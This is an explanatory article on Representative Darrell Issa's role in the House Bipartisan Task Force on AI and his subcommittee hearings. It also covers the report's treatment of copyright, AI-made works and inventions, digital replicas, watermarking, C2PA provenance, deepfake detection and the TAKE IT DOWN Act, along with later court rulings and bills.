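# Darrell Issa and the House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

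## Issa's seat on the task force and his earlier work on AI and intellectual property, 2023 to 2024

Darrell Issa, a Republican from the San Diego area who represented California's 48th district, was one of the 24 members of the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Leaders of both parties in the US House of Representatives set up the task force in February 2024, and it published its final report on 17 December 2024. Issa had owned a company that developed Viper car alarms. He also chaired the House Judiciary subcommittee on courts, intellectual property and the internet, which handles copyright and patent law. The report's chapter on intellectual property names no author, but people connect Issa with it mainly because he chaired that subcommittee.

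Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing works. Training data is the material such a system learns from, much of it under copyright. A copyright gives the creator of an original work temporary control over copying it. A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in exchange for publishing how to make it. Fair use, a rule in US copyright law that judges apply case by case, permits some uses of a protected work without the owner's permission.

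### The task force

A House task force is a temporary group of members whom party leaders appoint to study a subject. It can take evidence and publish advice, but it cannot amend or pass bills, as committees and the full House can. Issa was one of 24 advisers on the task force, but as chair of the subcommittee he could call hearings and bring other members' bills before it.

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force on 20 February 2024 and appointed twelve members each. Two Californians led it, the Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its mandate was to find out how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI and to consider what "guardrails" the country might need (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). The members were to consult the committees responsible for each subject and write a comprehensive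 report with principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. According to that report, they came from 20 committees, held hearings and closed roundtables, and heard from more than 100 experts.

Issa welcomed the appointment and warned against early regulation. In *Two San Diego Representatives Named to House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*, the journalist Miriam Raftery (2024) quotes him as saying that government should first "listen, learn" and settle on getting the most good out of AI. His remarks there concern American leadership in technology in general and do not mention copyright or patents. Raftery adds that he had already held a roundtable with more than 20 industry leaders and planned further forums. His views on intellectual property are found instead in the subcommittee's hearings, two of which took place before the task force existed.

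### May 2023: training data and copyright

The subcommittee held its first hearing on AI and intellectual property, titled "Interoperability of AI and Copyright Law", on 17 May 2023. Five days earlier, Issa's office had published *Issa Plans Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), which included a statement about the "profound transformation" that generative AI was bringing to creative work. The Federalist Society's *Congress Explores AI and Copyright Law* quotes the same statement, including its call for a "delicate balance" between copyright holders and new creativity.

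These lines are poor evidence of what Issa himself thought. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), he read out much of the same wording and then told the room that the text was "a hybrid of GPT and my staff". He stopped at the sentence about balance and rephrased it. His questions and closing remarks are better evidence, because he seems to have made them without a script.

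The witnesses first disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argued that it is when the developer extracts only facts and patterns from the works. When Lieu questioned him, he accepted that training a model on Taylor Swift's songs meant downloading them. He still called that fair use, but said a model that gave users her lyrics might go too far. Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer and head of the PLUS Coalition, a non-profit concerned with information about images, replied that making the copies is itself infringement, however little the output resembles the originals. He added that photo agencies already sell licences for AI training, and that developers who copy without one undercut that market.

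Issa tested both camps with analogies. He showed a group portrait of Republican presidents that the artist Andy Thomas had made from photographs, said he was confident that Thomas had not paid for most of them, and asked whether that was fair use. He then compared training to education. A student or school pays for a textbook once, and the student can then use the knowledge freely. Issa reasoned that if training is learning, the comparison also implies that somebody pays for the book. Damle answered that machines learn so inefficiently that they need billions of works. Issa said that being "a bad student" was no reason for the material to be free. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied more persuasively that his own students learn a great deal from web pages they never pay for.

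Nobody solved the practical problem of how to pay artists whose work was used to train AI. Issa thought Congress could require developers to keep a searchable index of their training data, so artists could check whether it included their work. Dividing the money was harder. A streaming service can count how often it plays a song, but Callison-Burch said it was impossible to measure how much Stephen King or an anonymous Reddit post had contributed to a model's output. One share in a trillion would be worth almost nothing. The songwriter Dan Navarro objected to a compulsory licence, which the law would impose on the owner, because he wanted to be able to refuse permission.

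At the very end, Issa suggested that money from the use of training data could go to the copyright industry as a whole where nobody could trace it to individual artists. He compared this to orphan works, whose owners nobody can find but which are not simply free to use. He said no statute provided such a remedy, though one could. The idea avoids the measuring problem, but it leaves open who would set the sum and would not give Navarro his right of refusal.

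He closed with the worry that a computer could generate trillions of songs or images, and its owner could then accuse later human artists of copying works they had never seen. Issa said one of his challenges would be to limit machine-generated applications for copyrights, patents and trademarks that served only to block human creators.

### February 2024: voice and likeness

In August 2023, the Copyright Office opened an inquiry to help decide whether new rules or laws were necessary. According to Medill's *Decisions around artificial intelligence and copyright not easy, says top copyright official* (2023), the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, said it had received a large number of comments from individual creators, many of them worried about the use of their work.

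The subcommittee next examined a gap in copyright law, which protects a recording or a lyric but not the sound of a singer's voice. On 2 February 2024, during Grammy week, Issa took the subcommittee to Los Angeles for a hearing called "Identity in the Age of AI". He opened with an imitation of the late Johnny Cash. The country singer Lainey Wilson testified that fake online advertisements had shown her selling weight-loss gummies. The other witnesses were Harvey Mason Jr. of the Recording Academy, Christopher Mohr of the Software and Information Industry Association and Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

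State laws on the use of a person's identity differ, and Issa said at the hearing that some were models for Congress while others might need federal intervention. He wanted a uniform national standard, according to the hearing transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024). Rothman agreed that federal law could make the rules more consistent, but she argued that many victims already had winning cases under state law and federal false endorsement law.

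The sharper dispute was over whether performers should be able to sell the rights to their own voices. Rothman said a federal law should let them license particular uses but forbid them to sign away the whole right, because a beginner has little power to refuse a record company's first contract. Issa told her he "couldn't agree with you more" and described permanent ownership of another person's likeness as a kind of slavery. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, countered that a person who cannot sell a voice does not really own it, and Mason agreed with him. Mason supported the No AI FRAUD Act, a bipartisan bill to create a property right in voice and likeness, and said its safeguards included having lawyers present when a performer signs. The Federalist Society's *Congress Elevates Interest in AI* also notes support for the bill among the witnesses. Issa did not commit himself to the bill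 in the exchanges about it.

He also asked whether a singer who loses her voice and uses AI to make new songs in that voice should get a copyright, a question that anticipated the next hearing. Rothman thought that a work under an artist's control was not very different from one made with existing pitch-shifting tools. When she hesitated over the general rule, Issa reminded her that Congress could settle the matter by legislation, whatever the Copyright Office had decided.

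At the end of the Los Angeles hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Hank Johnson of Georgia, thanked Issa for insisting on the subcommittee's jurisdiction while other committees were "seeking to have primacy". Eighteen days later, House leaders created a task force that spanned all of these committees.

### April 2024: works and inventions made with AI

Issa was a member of the task force by the third hearing, on 10 April 2024. The hearing was about how much a human must contribute before a work or invention made with AI deserves protection. The Copyright Office had issued guidance a year earlier under which only the human-made parts of a work qualify and applicants must identify the rest. The Patent and Trademark Office's guidance, published in February 2024, also made protection depend on how much a human contributed.

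In the transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), Issa said the subcommittee meant to be "forward leaning" in protecting works made with AI. He said no work was yet wholly AI-generated, because a person always has to tell the system what to make. His example was a new Billy Joel video, in which AI had put the singer's face, at several ages, onto actors. His emphasis had changed since May 2023, when he was worried about excessive claims to machine-made work. The two positions are compatible if the law can separate an artist's use of a tool from mass production by machine, and most of the hearing was about whether it can.

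Sandra Aistars, a law professor at George Mason University, wanted officials to ask whether a work was the artist's own intellectual conception. She thought that asking artists to subtract the machine's share from the finished work was the wrong test. Kristelia Garcia, of Georgetown University, accepted much of this but worried about how many works AI could produce. In her example, someone asks a system for a cat in a bathtub and gets 8,000 versions. If each were copyrighted, nobody else could safely draw a cat in a bathtub. Garcia advised Congress to wait, because the Copyright Office had made only four decisions on generative AI and was still reviewing more than 10,000 public comments.

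Joshua Landau, of a technology trade association, and Claire Laporte, representing the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, disagreed about patents. Landau warned that foreign rivals could flood the Patent Office with machine-made inventions. Laporte thought the new guidance was the greater danger. She said US law already required that a human conceive the invention, and an extra inquiry into software would make every lawsuit more expensive. It could also deny a patent to an invention that would have qualified if someone had found it by older methods.

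Issa proposed a different test. A patent must explain an invention well enough for a person of ordinary skill to reproduce it, and the invention must not be obvious to such a person. He suggested that applicants disclose their prompts and the AI library they had used, so that an examiner could judge whether anybody with the same machine would have reached the result after a few attempts. Laporte answered that a reader can make a new enzyme from its description without knowing which software found it. The transcript prints this answer under Aistars's name, but the speaker is plainly Laporte, discussing her own company's genetic work. Her answer is good on reproducing the invention but weaker on obviousness, where the ease of finding the enzyme matters.

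Issa then linked the question of copyright in AI output to the question of training data. He argued that without copyright, the people who make the output earn less from it, which leaves less money to pay the artists whose works were used in training. That in turn helps developers who say that training is fair use and that they owe nothing. Garcia saw a legal obstacle because a derivative work, meaning one based on an earlier work, must draw on a particular original with its owner's permission, and a model draws on billions of works without permission. Aistars preferred to treat the issues separately, by making developers pay for training and protecting artists who use the tools creatively.

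Other members wrote the bills discussed at these hearings. In Los Angeles, Issa had given Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, time to describe a draft bill that would make developers disclose the protected works in their training data. In April he thanked Schiff for introducing it and said the subcommittee would take it up along with a forthcoming bill by Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican. Issa also announced more roundtables. In closing, he joked that every witness had told Congress to do nothing except perhaps undo what had already been done, and said he saw "a lot of potential wisdom in that".

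### Who shaped the intellectual property chapter

Issa probably contributed to the report's chapter on intellectual property. He had spent a year on the subject, and House leaders said they had chosen members to represent the committees responsible. The chapter's footnotes also cite subcommittee hearings on AI-assisted inventions and on competition with China. The task force also consulted the responsible committees, which gave a chair who wanted to protect his jurisdiction a second way to comment on a draft.

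The footnotes show that whoever drafted the chapter used the subcommittee's record, but not that Issa brought it to them. Anybody looking for House testimony on AI and patents would have used that record. Three other members of the task force also sat on the subcommittee and could have passed it on: Cline, Laurel Lee of Florida and Lieu. All three attended the April 2024 hearing, and Lieu, as co-chair, was responsible for the whole report.

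The leaders also did not credit individual members with particular parts of the report. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, the accompanying release from Hakeem Jeffries' office, lists the 24 members without their subjects. In it, Jeffries thanked "the entire Task Force", and Lieu described a shared vision and singled out the work of the staff. It is reasonable to infer from Issa's position and hearings that he concentrated on this chapter, but the evidence does not show that he wrote it or that its recommendations were his own.

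## What the report said about copyright, patents and innovation

The task force took no side on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted works without permission, leaving that question to the courts. It recommended clarifying intellectual property law but did not say how.

This caution follows from the principles the task force set for the whole report. Before writing a rule for AI, Congress should ask whether the problem is new or whether existing law already covers it. It should promote innovation, proceed in small steps and avoid regulating a problem before anyone understands it. The first principle is hard to apply to copyright. Judges have applied fair use to video recorders and search engines, which suggests that they can apply it to AI. But unlike a video recorder, AI can produce new works that compete with the ones it was trained on.

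The report has 253 pages, 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The intellectual property chapter contains five of the findings and two of the recommendations. One finding is that it was unclear whether Congress needed to act on some questions, since several were already before the courts. Three others concern creators: generative AI challenges them in a way that earlier technology did not, they often cannot tell whether a developer has used their works, and deepfakes are a growing problem.

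The first recommendation was to clarify intellectual property laws, regulations and agency work, and the second was to counter the harm from deepfakes. Two days after the report was published, *US House report urges caution for AI regulation over IP rights* (Robertson, 2024) highlighted its request that agencies explain how AI fits with copyright and patent rights. This request was the easier part to carry out, because agencies can revise their guidance without an act of Congress.

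### Training on copyrighted works

According to the task force, copyright owners object that developers copy whole works to build commercial products, while developers answer that the copies are a temporary step in training that no user sees and do not reduce the value of the works.

Judges decide such disputes by weighing four factors in the Copyright Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). The first is the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character. Developers say that extracting patterns from a novel is very different from reading it, while copyright owners point out that the resulting product is sold. The second factor, the nature of the work, favours novelists and songwriters because copyright protects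 creative expression more strongly than facts.

The third factor is how much of the work was used. Developers usually copy all of it, so they have to show that they needed to. The fourth is the effect on the market for the work, which the Supreme Court has called the most important factor. Developers say that nobody decides against buying a book because it is in a training set. Copyright owners reply that they lose licence fees and that the finished model may compete with them.

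AI developers and copyright owners both cite a 2015 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that Google could scan millions of library books in full, without permission, to build a search tool that showed users short snippets. Developers say the ruling proves that a company may copy entire works if its purpose is different enough. Owners rely on the court's reasoning that Google's tool helped people find books and could lead them to buy one, and that the snippets were too short to replace the book. A chatbot that writes a full summary, or a rival novel, may leave readers with less reason to buy the original. The ruling shows that copying a whole work is not always unlawful, but it does not settle what happens when the resulting product competes with the work.

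When the report came out, no court had ruled on generative AI and fair use. Copyright owners have now filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies, according to one count that the Congressional Research Service cites. Two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on the question in June 2025, in separate cases against Anthropic and Meta. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up whose AI searched legal opinions but did not write anything.

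| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours developer | Favours developer | Favours owner |
| Nature of the work | Favours owner | Favours owner | Slightly favours developer |
| Amount taken | Favours developer | Favours developer | Favours owner |
| Effect on the market | Favours developer | Favours developer, for lack of evidence of harm | Favours owner |
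| Result | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Training was fair use | Training was not fair use |

The two California judges agreed that training is highly transformative but disagreed about what counts as market harm. In *Bartz*, the judge asked whether Anthropic's model, Claude, produced infringing copies that would replace the authors' books, and found that it did not. The judge in *Kadrey* thought that lawful output could also count against a developer, for example if a model produces many books on the same subject as the author's. Meta won because the authors had not gathered evidence of such harm, and the judge suggested that other copyright owners might win if they did. The Copyright Office has also argued that such competition may weigh against fair use, though some scholars disagree. Much of the dispute now depends on whether lawful output counts,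 because the developers' claim that training does not reduce a work's value is far stronger if only infringing copies do.

The judges also differed over piracy. Both companies had downloaded books from pirate sites. In *Kadrey*, the judge treated the downloading as part of the training, and so as fair. The *Bartz* judge considered it separately and held that Anthropic could not keep pirated books in a permanent library, of which it used only parts for training. Although the authors had lost on training itself, Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to copyright owners and their lawyers, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Because of the settlement, *Bartz* is unlikely to produce an appeals ruling on fair use, which weakens any plan to wait for the courts.

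The ROSS case produced the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. A contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers drew on thousands of headnotes for their questions. The trial judge found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 of those headnotes had been copied.

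ROSS's users never saw a headnote, so the company could argue much as developers do about transitory copies, but the court thought this made little difference. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the judges' reasoning that Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The judges said Google Books did not help ROSS because Google's search had a different purpose from reading and could send people to buy the books, while ROSS meant to replace Westlaw. Using the headnotes was easier, but ROSS did not need them, since it could have written its questions from about ten million opinions that nobody owns.

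The ruling is fairly narrow. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system created no new expression. The ruling also does not bind courts in California. Even so, copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning almost immediately in pending AI lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Under that reasoning, a developer that trains on a rival's work to build a substitute has a weak defence if it argues that its copies were temporary. The developer of a general chatbot can still argue that its purpose is different.

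The executive branch has been less neutral than the task force. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House, in its legislative framework of March 2026, wrote that AI training does not violate copyright law, acknowledged that others disagree and asked Congress not to interfere with the courts' decision. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence in a copyright lawsuit. The Copyright Office's position is closer to the task force's. In a prepublication report of May 2025, it concluded that some training will qualify as fair use and some will not.

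If copyright owners win, developers will need licences for an enormous number of works. The White House suggested that Congress consider letting owners bargain as a group without breaking antitrust law. Scholars disagree about whether collecting societies like those in the music business could handle the volume. The Copyright Office prefers to let voluntary licensing develop without government intervention for now. It also has reservations about compulsory licences, which Navarro had objected to at Issa's first hearing.

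### Works made with AI

The task force illustrated the problem of human authorship with the country singer Randy Travis, who lost most of his ability to sing after a stroke in 2013. In 2024 he released a song that another singer had recorded and AI software had converted to Travis's voice. Software produced the vocal that listeners hear, but people chose the song, performed it and decided how the result should sound. Three months before the song came out, Issa had asked Rothman in Los Angeles about almost the same situation.

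Under the Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance, protection depends on how much creative control a person had over the expression in the work. A prompt alone is not enough, but a creative arrangement of AI-made parts can qualify. The task force had doubts about this guidance, which can be hard to apply, as the office's own decisions show. The office refused to register an image that combined an applicant's own photograph with the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the AI system had decided how to combine the two. Travis's recording also began with human work that software then altered. Any difference between the two cases must lie in how closely his producers controlled the outcome.

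The courts have since settled the simplest case. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture that he said an AI system had made autonomously. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a copyrighted work must have a human author in the first instance. The judges noted that the Copyright Act refers to an author's lifespan, family, nationality and signature, none of which a machine has. They based their ruling on the statute and did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, so Congress might be able to change the rule. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026.

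Thaler's case offers little guidance for artists like Travis, because Thaler disclaimed any creative part in the picture. A pending case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, is more useful because the applicant made an image with AI, modified it and refused to disclaim the AI-made portions. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial, and they disagree about whether a person can own what a system makes from prompts.

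The Copyright Office responded in January 2025, a month after the task force asked for clarity. It reasoned that prompts express ideas, which copyright does not protect, and that the user does not control how the system turns them into a picture. The office compared the user to a client who gives an artist general directions. Supporters of wider protection compare AI to a camera instead, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author by choosing the composition and lighting. The camera comparison works better for someone who revises an image many times than for someone who accepts the first result. The office said its conclusions applied to currently available technology and noted that it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-made material. It also said new legislation was unnecessary because each work needs its own analysis.

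### Inventions made with AI

Thaler had also tried to name an AI system as an inventor, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law. The ruling left open who counts as the inventor when a person and a machine work together.

The Patent and Trademark Office's guidance of February 2024 required at least one person to make a "significant" contribution to the invention. Someone who only gave an AI system a problem and recognised a good answer would not qualify, but someone who designed a prompt to draw out a particular kind of solution might. The office borrowed this test from the rules for deciding which members of a human team count as joint inventors.

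The task force doubted this guidance too. At the April 2024 hearing, Laporte had criticised it as an extra inquiry that would make lawsuits more expensive. In November 2025 the office withdrew it and largely adopted her view. The replacement treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the joint-inventor test only among people. The examiner asks whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. This is simpler, but if a system proposes a complete new molecule and a chemist recognises its value, it is still unclear whether the chemist conceived it.

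The report also raised a worry that AI will make more inventions obvious. Examiners judge obviousness by the standard of a person of ordinary skill in the field. If that person now has an AI system that can search thousands of designs in an afternoon, many results that once took ingenuity become routine, and fewer deserve a patent. Companies could lose protection for the results of expensive research in which only the last step looked easy. Issa's suggestion in April 2024 that applicants disclose their prompts addressed the same problem. The November 2025 guidance covers inventorship and does not address obviousness.

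### Disclosure and the case for waiting

The task force found that creators often cannot tell whether developers have used their works, but it did not recommend requiring developers to disclose their training data. Several members already knew of the idea. Issa had suggested a searchable index in May 2023, and in February 2024 he had given Schiff time to describe a draft disclosure bill, which Schiff introduced that April. Issa may have influenced the chapter, but its recommendations do not include his index, and he may not have pressed for it.

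The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for publishers, complained that Congress must do more. The task force was cautious because lawsuits were pending, and a new law could interfere with them before judges had decided how existing law applies. It also worried that strict rules might drive developers to other countries. That worry has some basis, because copyright law is national and Japan, for example, permits a good deal of copying for AI training.

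Both reasons are better arguments against deciding fair use than against requiring disclosure. A disclosure rule would leave judges free to decide whether training is lawful, and it would help copyright owners bring the cases that judges are supposed to use to develop the law. It would also help owners who sue over a model's output, because they have to prove that the system copied their work, and evidence that the work was in the training data can show that the system had access to it. The worry about developers leaving applies to disclosure too, since a list of training data is expensive to compile and may reveal trade secrets. But a rule that covered every model sold in the United States would remove much of the reason to leave.

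Members of Congress have proposed two main ways to provide this information. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, first introduced the TRAIN Act in November 2024, weeks before the report came out. He reintroduced it in July 2025 with Schiff, by then a senator, and two Republicans, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright in Congress*. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House in January 2026. The bill would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records to find out whether their work had been used. Developers would not have to publish anything in advance, so each owner would have to take the first step.

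The CLEAR Act, which Schiff introduced with the Utah Republican John Curtis in February 2026, would put that burden on developers. They would have to report the copyrighted works in their training data, and owners could sue those who didn't, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026). A developer would have to file a sufficiently detailed summary of each work with the Copyright Office at least 30 days before releasing a new model commercially or using it commercially inside the company, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners*. Developers of existing models would have to file as well, and the office would publish all the notices in an online database. This comes close to Issa's index. Compared with a right to a subpoena, it would be much more useful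 to an individual artist but much more expensive for a developer whose model learned from billions of works.

Other proposals would go further and make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

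## What the report said about digital replicas and content provenance

The second recommendation in the report's intellectual property chapter concerns deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. Lawyers call a deepfake that copies a real person's voice or appearance a digital replica. The task force wrote a separate chapter on content authenticity, which is about finding out where content came from and whether anyone has altered it.

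### Voices and likenesses

The task force's example of a digital replica was "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that an anonymous musician posted in April 2023 with vocals that AI had made to sound like Drake and The Weeknd. It drew millions of plays before Universal Music, which released both singers' records, had it removed from the main streaming services.

Copyright law gave Universal few grounds for objecting to the track. The copyright in a recording covers the particular sounds on it, and US law expressly allows new recordings that imitate them. The melody and lyrics were also new, and a voice is not an authored work. Universal's notice to YouTube reportedly relied on a short sample in the track, a real recording of a producer's spoken tag. The label could also have objected to the use of Drake's recordings to train the voice software, but whether such training is fair use is unsettled.

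Federal trademark law lets people sue over a false suggestion that they endorse a product. They have to show that the public is likely to be confused, which is difficult for someone the public has never heard of. Trademark law also concerns commerce, so it does little for a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her.

Most of the remaining protection comes from the right of publicity under state law. Some states protect only people whose identity has commercial value, and some protect a name and picture but not a voice. The right lasts 70 years after death in California and 100 in Indiana. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Tennessee created a right to one's voice and visual likeness in 2024, with a section to protect record labels that have contracts with artists.

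In July 2024 the Copyright Office concluded that these laws left too many people unprotected and asked Congress for a new federal law. It wanted the law to cover everyone, famous or not, at least for their lifetime. People would be liable for knowingly distributing an unauthorised replica, but not for only making one. Individuals could license their replicas but could not sell the right to them outright, a position Rothman also took at the subcommittee's Los Angeles hearing. The office wanted states to be able to offer stronger protection. It advised against protecting an artist's style, because artists have always learned by borrowing from one another.

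Five months later, the task force was less definite. It offered a national right over one's own likeness as one option for Congress, and said free speech had to limit any such right. Satire, biography and news all depict real people without permission, sometimes very realistically. One member, the New York Democrat Yvette Clarke, wanted more. In a statement from her office, she noted that the task force had not set out to give detailed legislative recommendations, and called for a clear standard for identifying deepfakes and better tools for victims and prosecutors.

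### Watermarks

A replica law helps people after they have found a fake. The chapter on content authenticity deals with the earlier problem of recognising one.

The simplest method is a visible watermark, such as a logo in the corner of an image. Viewers need no special software to see it, but anyone can crop it out or paint over it.

An invisible watermark is a pattern that software hides in the content. In an image, the generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a detector that knows the pattern looks for it. In text, the generator can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, then choose more often from one half. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from the favoured half, usually give or take 7. A count of 140 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

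Invisible watermarks survive cropping and compression better than a logo does, but paraphrasing text or running an image through a second AI system can remove them. People who run an open-weight model, which they can download and modify, may be able to switch the watermark off. Companies also tend to use their own patterns, so a detector for one company's images will miss another's. An attacker who learns to copy a watermark can make a genuine photograph look fake by adding the watermark to it.

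### Signed metadata and C2PA

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date and camera type. Ordinary metadata is easy to edit, but a digital signature makes tampering detectable. The leading standard for signing a file's history comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021.

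Suppose someone asks an AI system for a picture of a flooded street, and the system follows the C2PA standard:

1. The system writes a list of statements about the image, including the fact that AI made it and the name of the tool. The standard calls this list a manifest.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file's content.
3. It signs the manifest and the hash with a secret key. A certificate identifies the company that holds the key.
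4. The user crops the picture in an editor that also follows the standard. The editor writes a new manifest that records the crop and refers to the first one, then calculates a new hash and signs again.
5. The user uploads the picture to a social media site. The site makes smaller copies for phones and discards the metadata, a common practice that saves space and stops people from accidentally publishing their location.

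If the site had checked the file before step 5, it could have recalculated the hash, confirmed the signature and labelled the picture as AI-made. After step 5 there is nothing left to check, so viewers see a flooded street with no label. The file looks like almost any real photograph online, because most cameras do not sign their pictures either.

An invisible watermark might still be in the picture, but the site needs the right detector to find it. The company that made the picture can also keep a copy of the manifest in an online database, along with a fingerprint, a compact description of how the picture looks. Software can then use the fingerprint to match the stripped copy to its manifest. Fingerprints still match after small changes to a picture, so they sometimes match two different pictures that look alike. A screenshot also loses the old metadata, because it is a new file.

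Signatures can also be wrong even when the cryptography works. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer used its multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken.

An accurate provenance record does not make the content true. A signed photograph of a real flood in 2019 is misleading if someone posts it as today's news, and a photographer can stage a scene in front of a camera that signs every picture. The signature identifies the device or company and records the edits, but it cannot show that the caption is true. An AI-made picture may be accurate as an illustration. People may also come to distrust everything unsigned, which would hurt witnesses with old phones and help politicians who want to disown a genuine recording.

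### Detection

When a picture has no watermark or recorded history, the remaining option is a classifier. Developers train this software on many real and AI-made examples to detect differences between them, such as unusual textures. It gives each new picture a score, and the user decides how high the score must be to call the picture fake. The main advantage of a classifier is that it works without cooperation from whoever made the picture, but it tends to do worse on pictures from newer generators or on copies that a site has compressed.

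The task force put the accuracy of fake-image detectors at 20% to 98%. Its source was a company's blog, so the figures are weak evidence. The range is also hard to interpret without knowing which fakes the testers used and how often each detector flagged real images as fake.

Even a detector that is right 98% of the time can be wrong about most of the pictures it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures on a site are AI-made, and the detector is equally accurate on AI-made and real pictures. It would flag 98 of the AI-made pictures and 198 of the 9,900 real ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged pictures would be real. A newsroom could use such a detector to decide which pictures to examine more closely, but a site that deleted every flagged picture would mostly delete real photographs.

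### Findings and recommendations on authenticity

The authenticity chapter contains four findings and six recommendations. The most important finding is that no single technical solution is best for authenticating content. The task force also found that digital identity technology, which lets people prove who they are online, can reduce fraud. This technology checks the person instead of the content, so a bank that uses it to verify a caller's identity has less need to determine whether the voice is real.

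The task force therefore recommended a combination of methods, chosen according to risk. It wanted Congress to work out the separate responsibilities of AI developers, content producers and the sites that distribute content. In the flood example, the site undid what the developer had done, so a rule for developers alone would have achieved nothing. The task force also recommended examining how existing laws apply to harmful synthetic content and making sure that victims have the tools they need.

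The most contested recommendation was to address "demonstrable harms, not speculative harms". There is a good case for it, since most synthetic content is harmless and a broad rule against fakes would also catch film effects and jokes. Congress can write narrow laws against fraud and sexual abuse because they have identifiable victims, but it is much harder to legislate against a general loss of trust in images without restricting ordinary speech. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, praised this priority in the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected.

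Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, objected in the same collection that acting only after harm leaves gaps that let preventable harm continue. She said Congress had made this mistake with social media. Her argument is strongest for intimate images, because punishing the person who posted one doesn't remove every copy. It also applies to provenance, which works only if cameras, editing software and websites have adopted a standard before a fake appears.

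It is also unclear what counts as demonstrable. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary, but nobody can show how many people stayed home because of them. The principle is therefore a better guide to what Congress should punish than to what technology it should support. The task force does not seem to have applied it to technology very strictly. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, read the report as encouraging the use of content authenticity practices.

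### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has since passed a law against one demonstrable harm, the publication of intimate images without the consent of the person shown. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, whether authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026).

The act closely matches the task force's advice, but the bill is older than the report. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced it in 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz first tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cory Booker of New Jersey objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*. The House eventually passed the bill 409 to 2. One of the opponents, Eric Burlison of Missouri,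 had served on the task force.

Websites had a year to prepare for the removal rules, which took effect on 19 May 2026. They must now give victims a way to request removal of an image, and must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these rules. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no process for making them. It had already reminded Meta, TikTok, X and other large companies of their duties.

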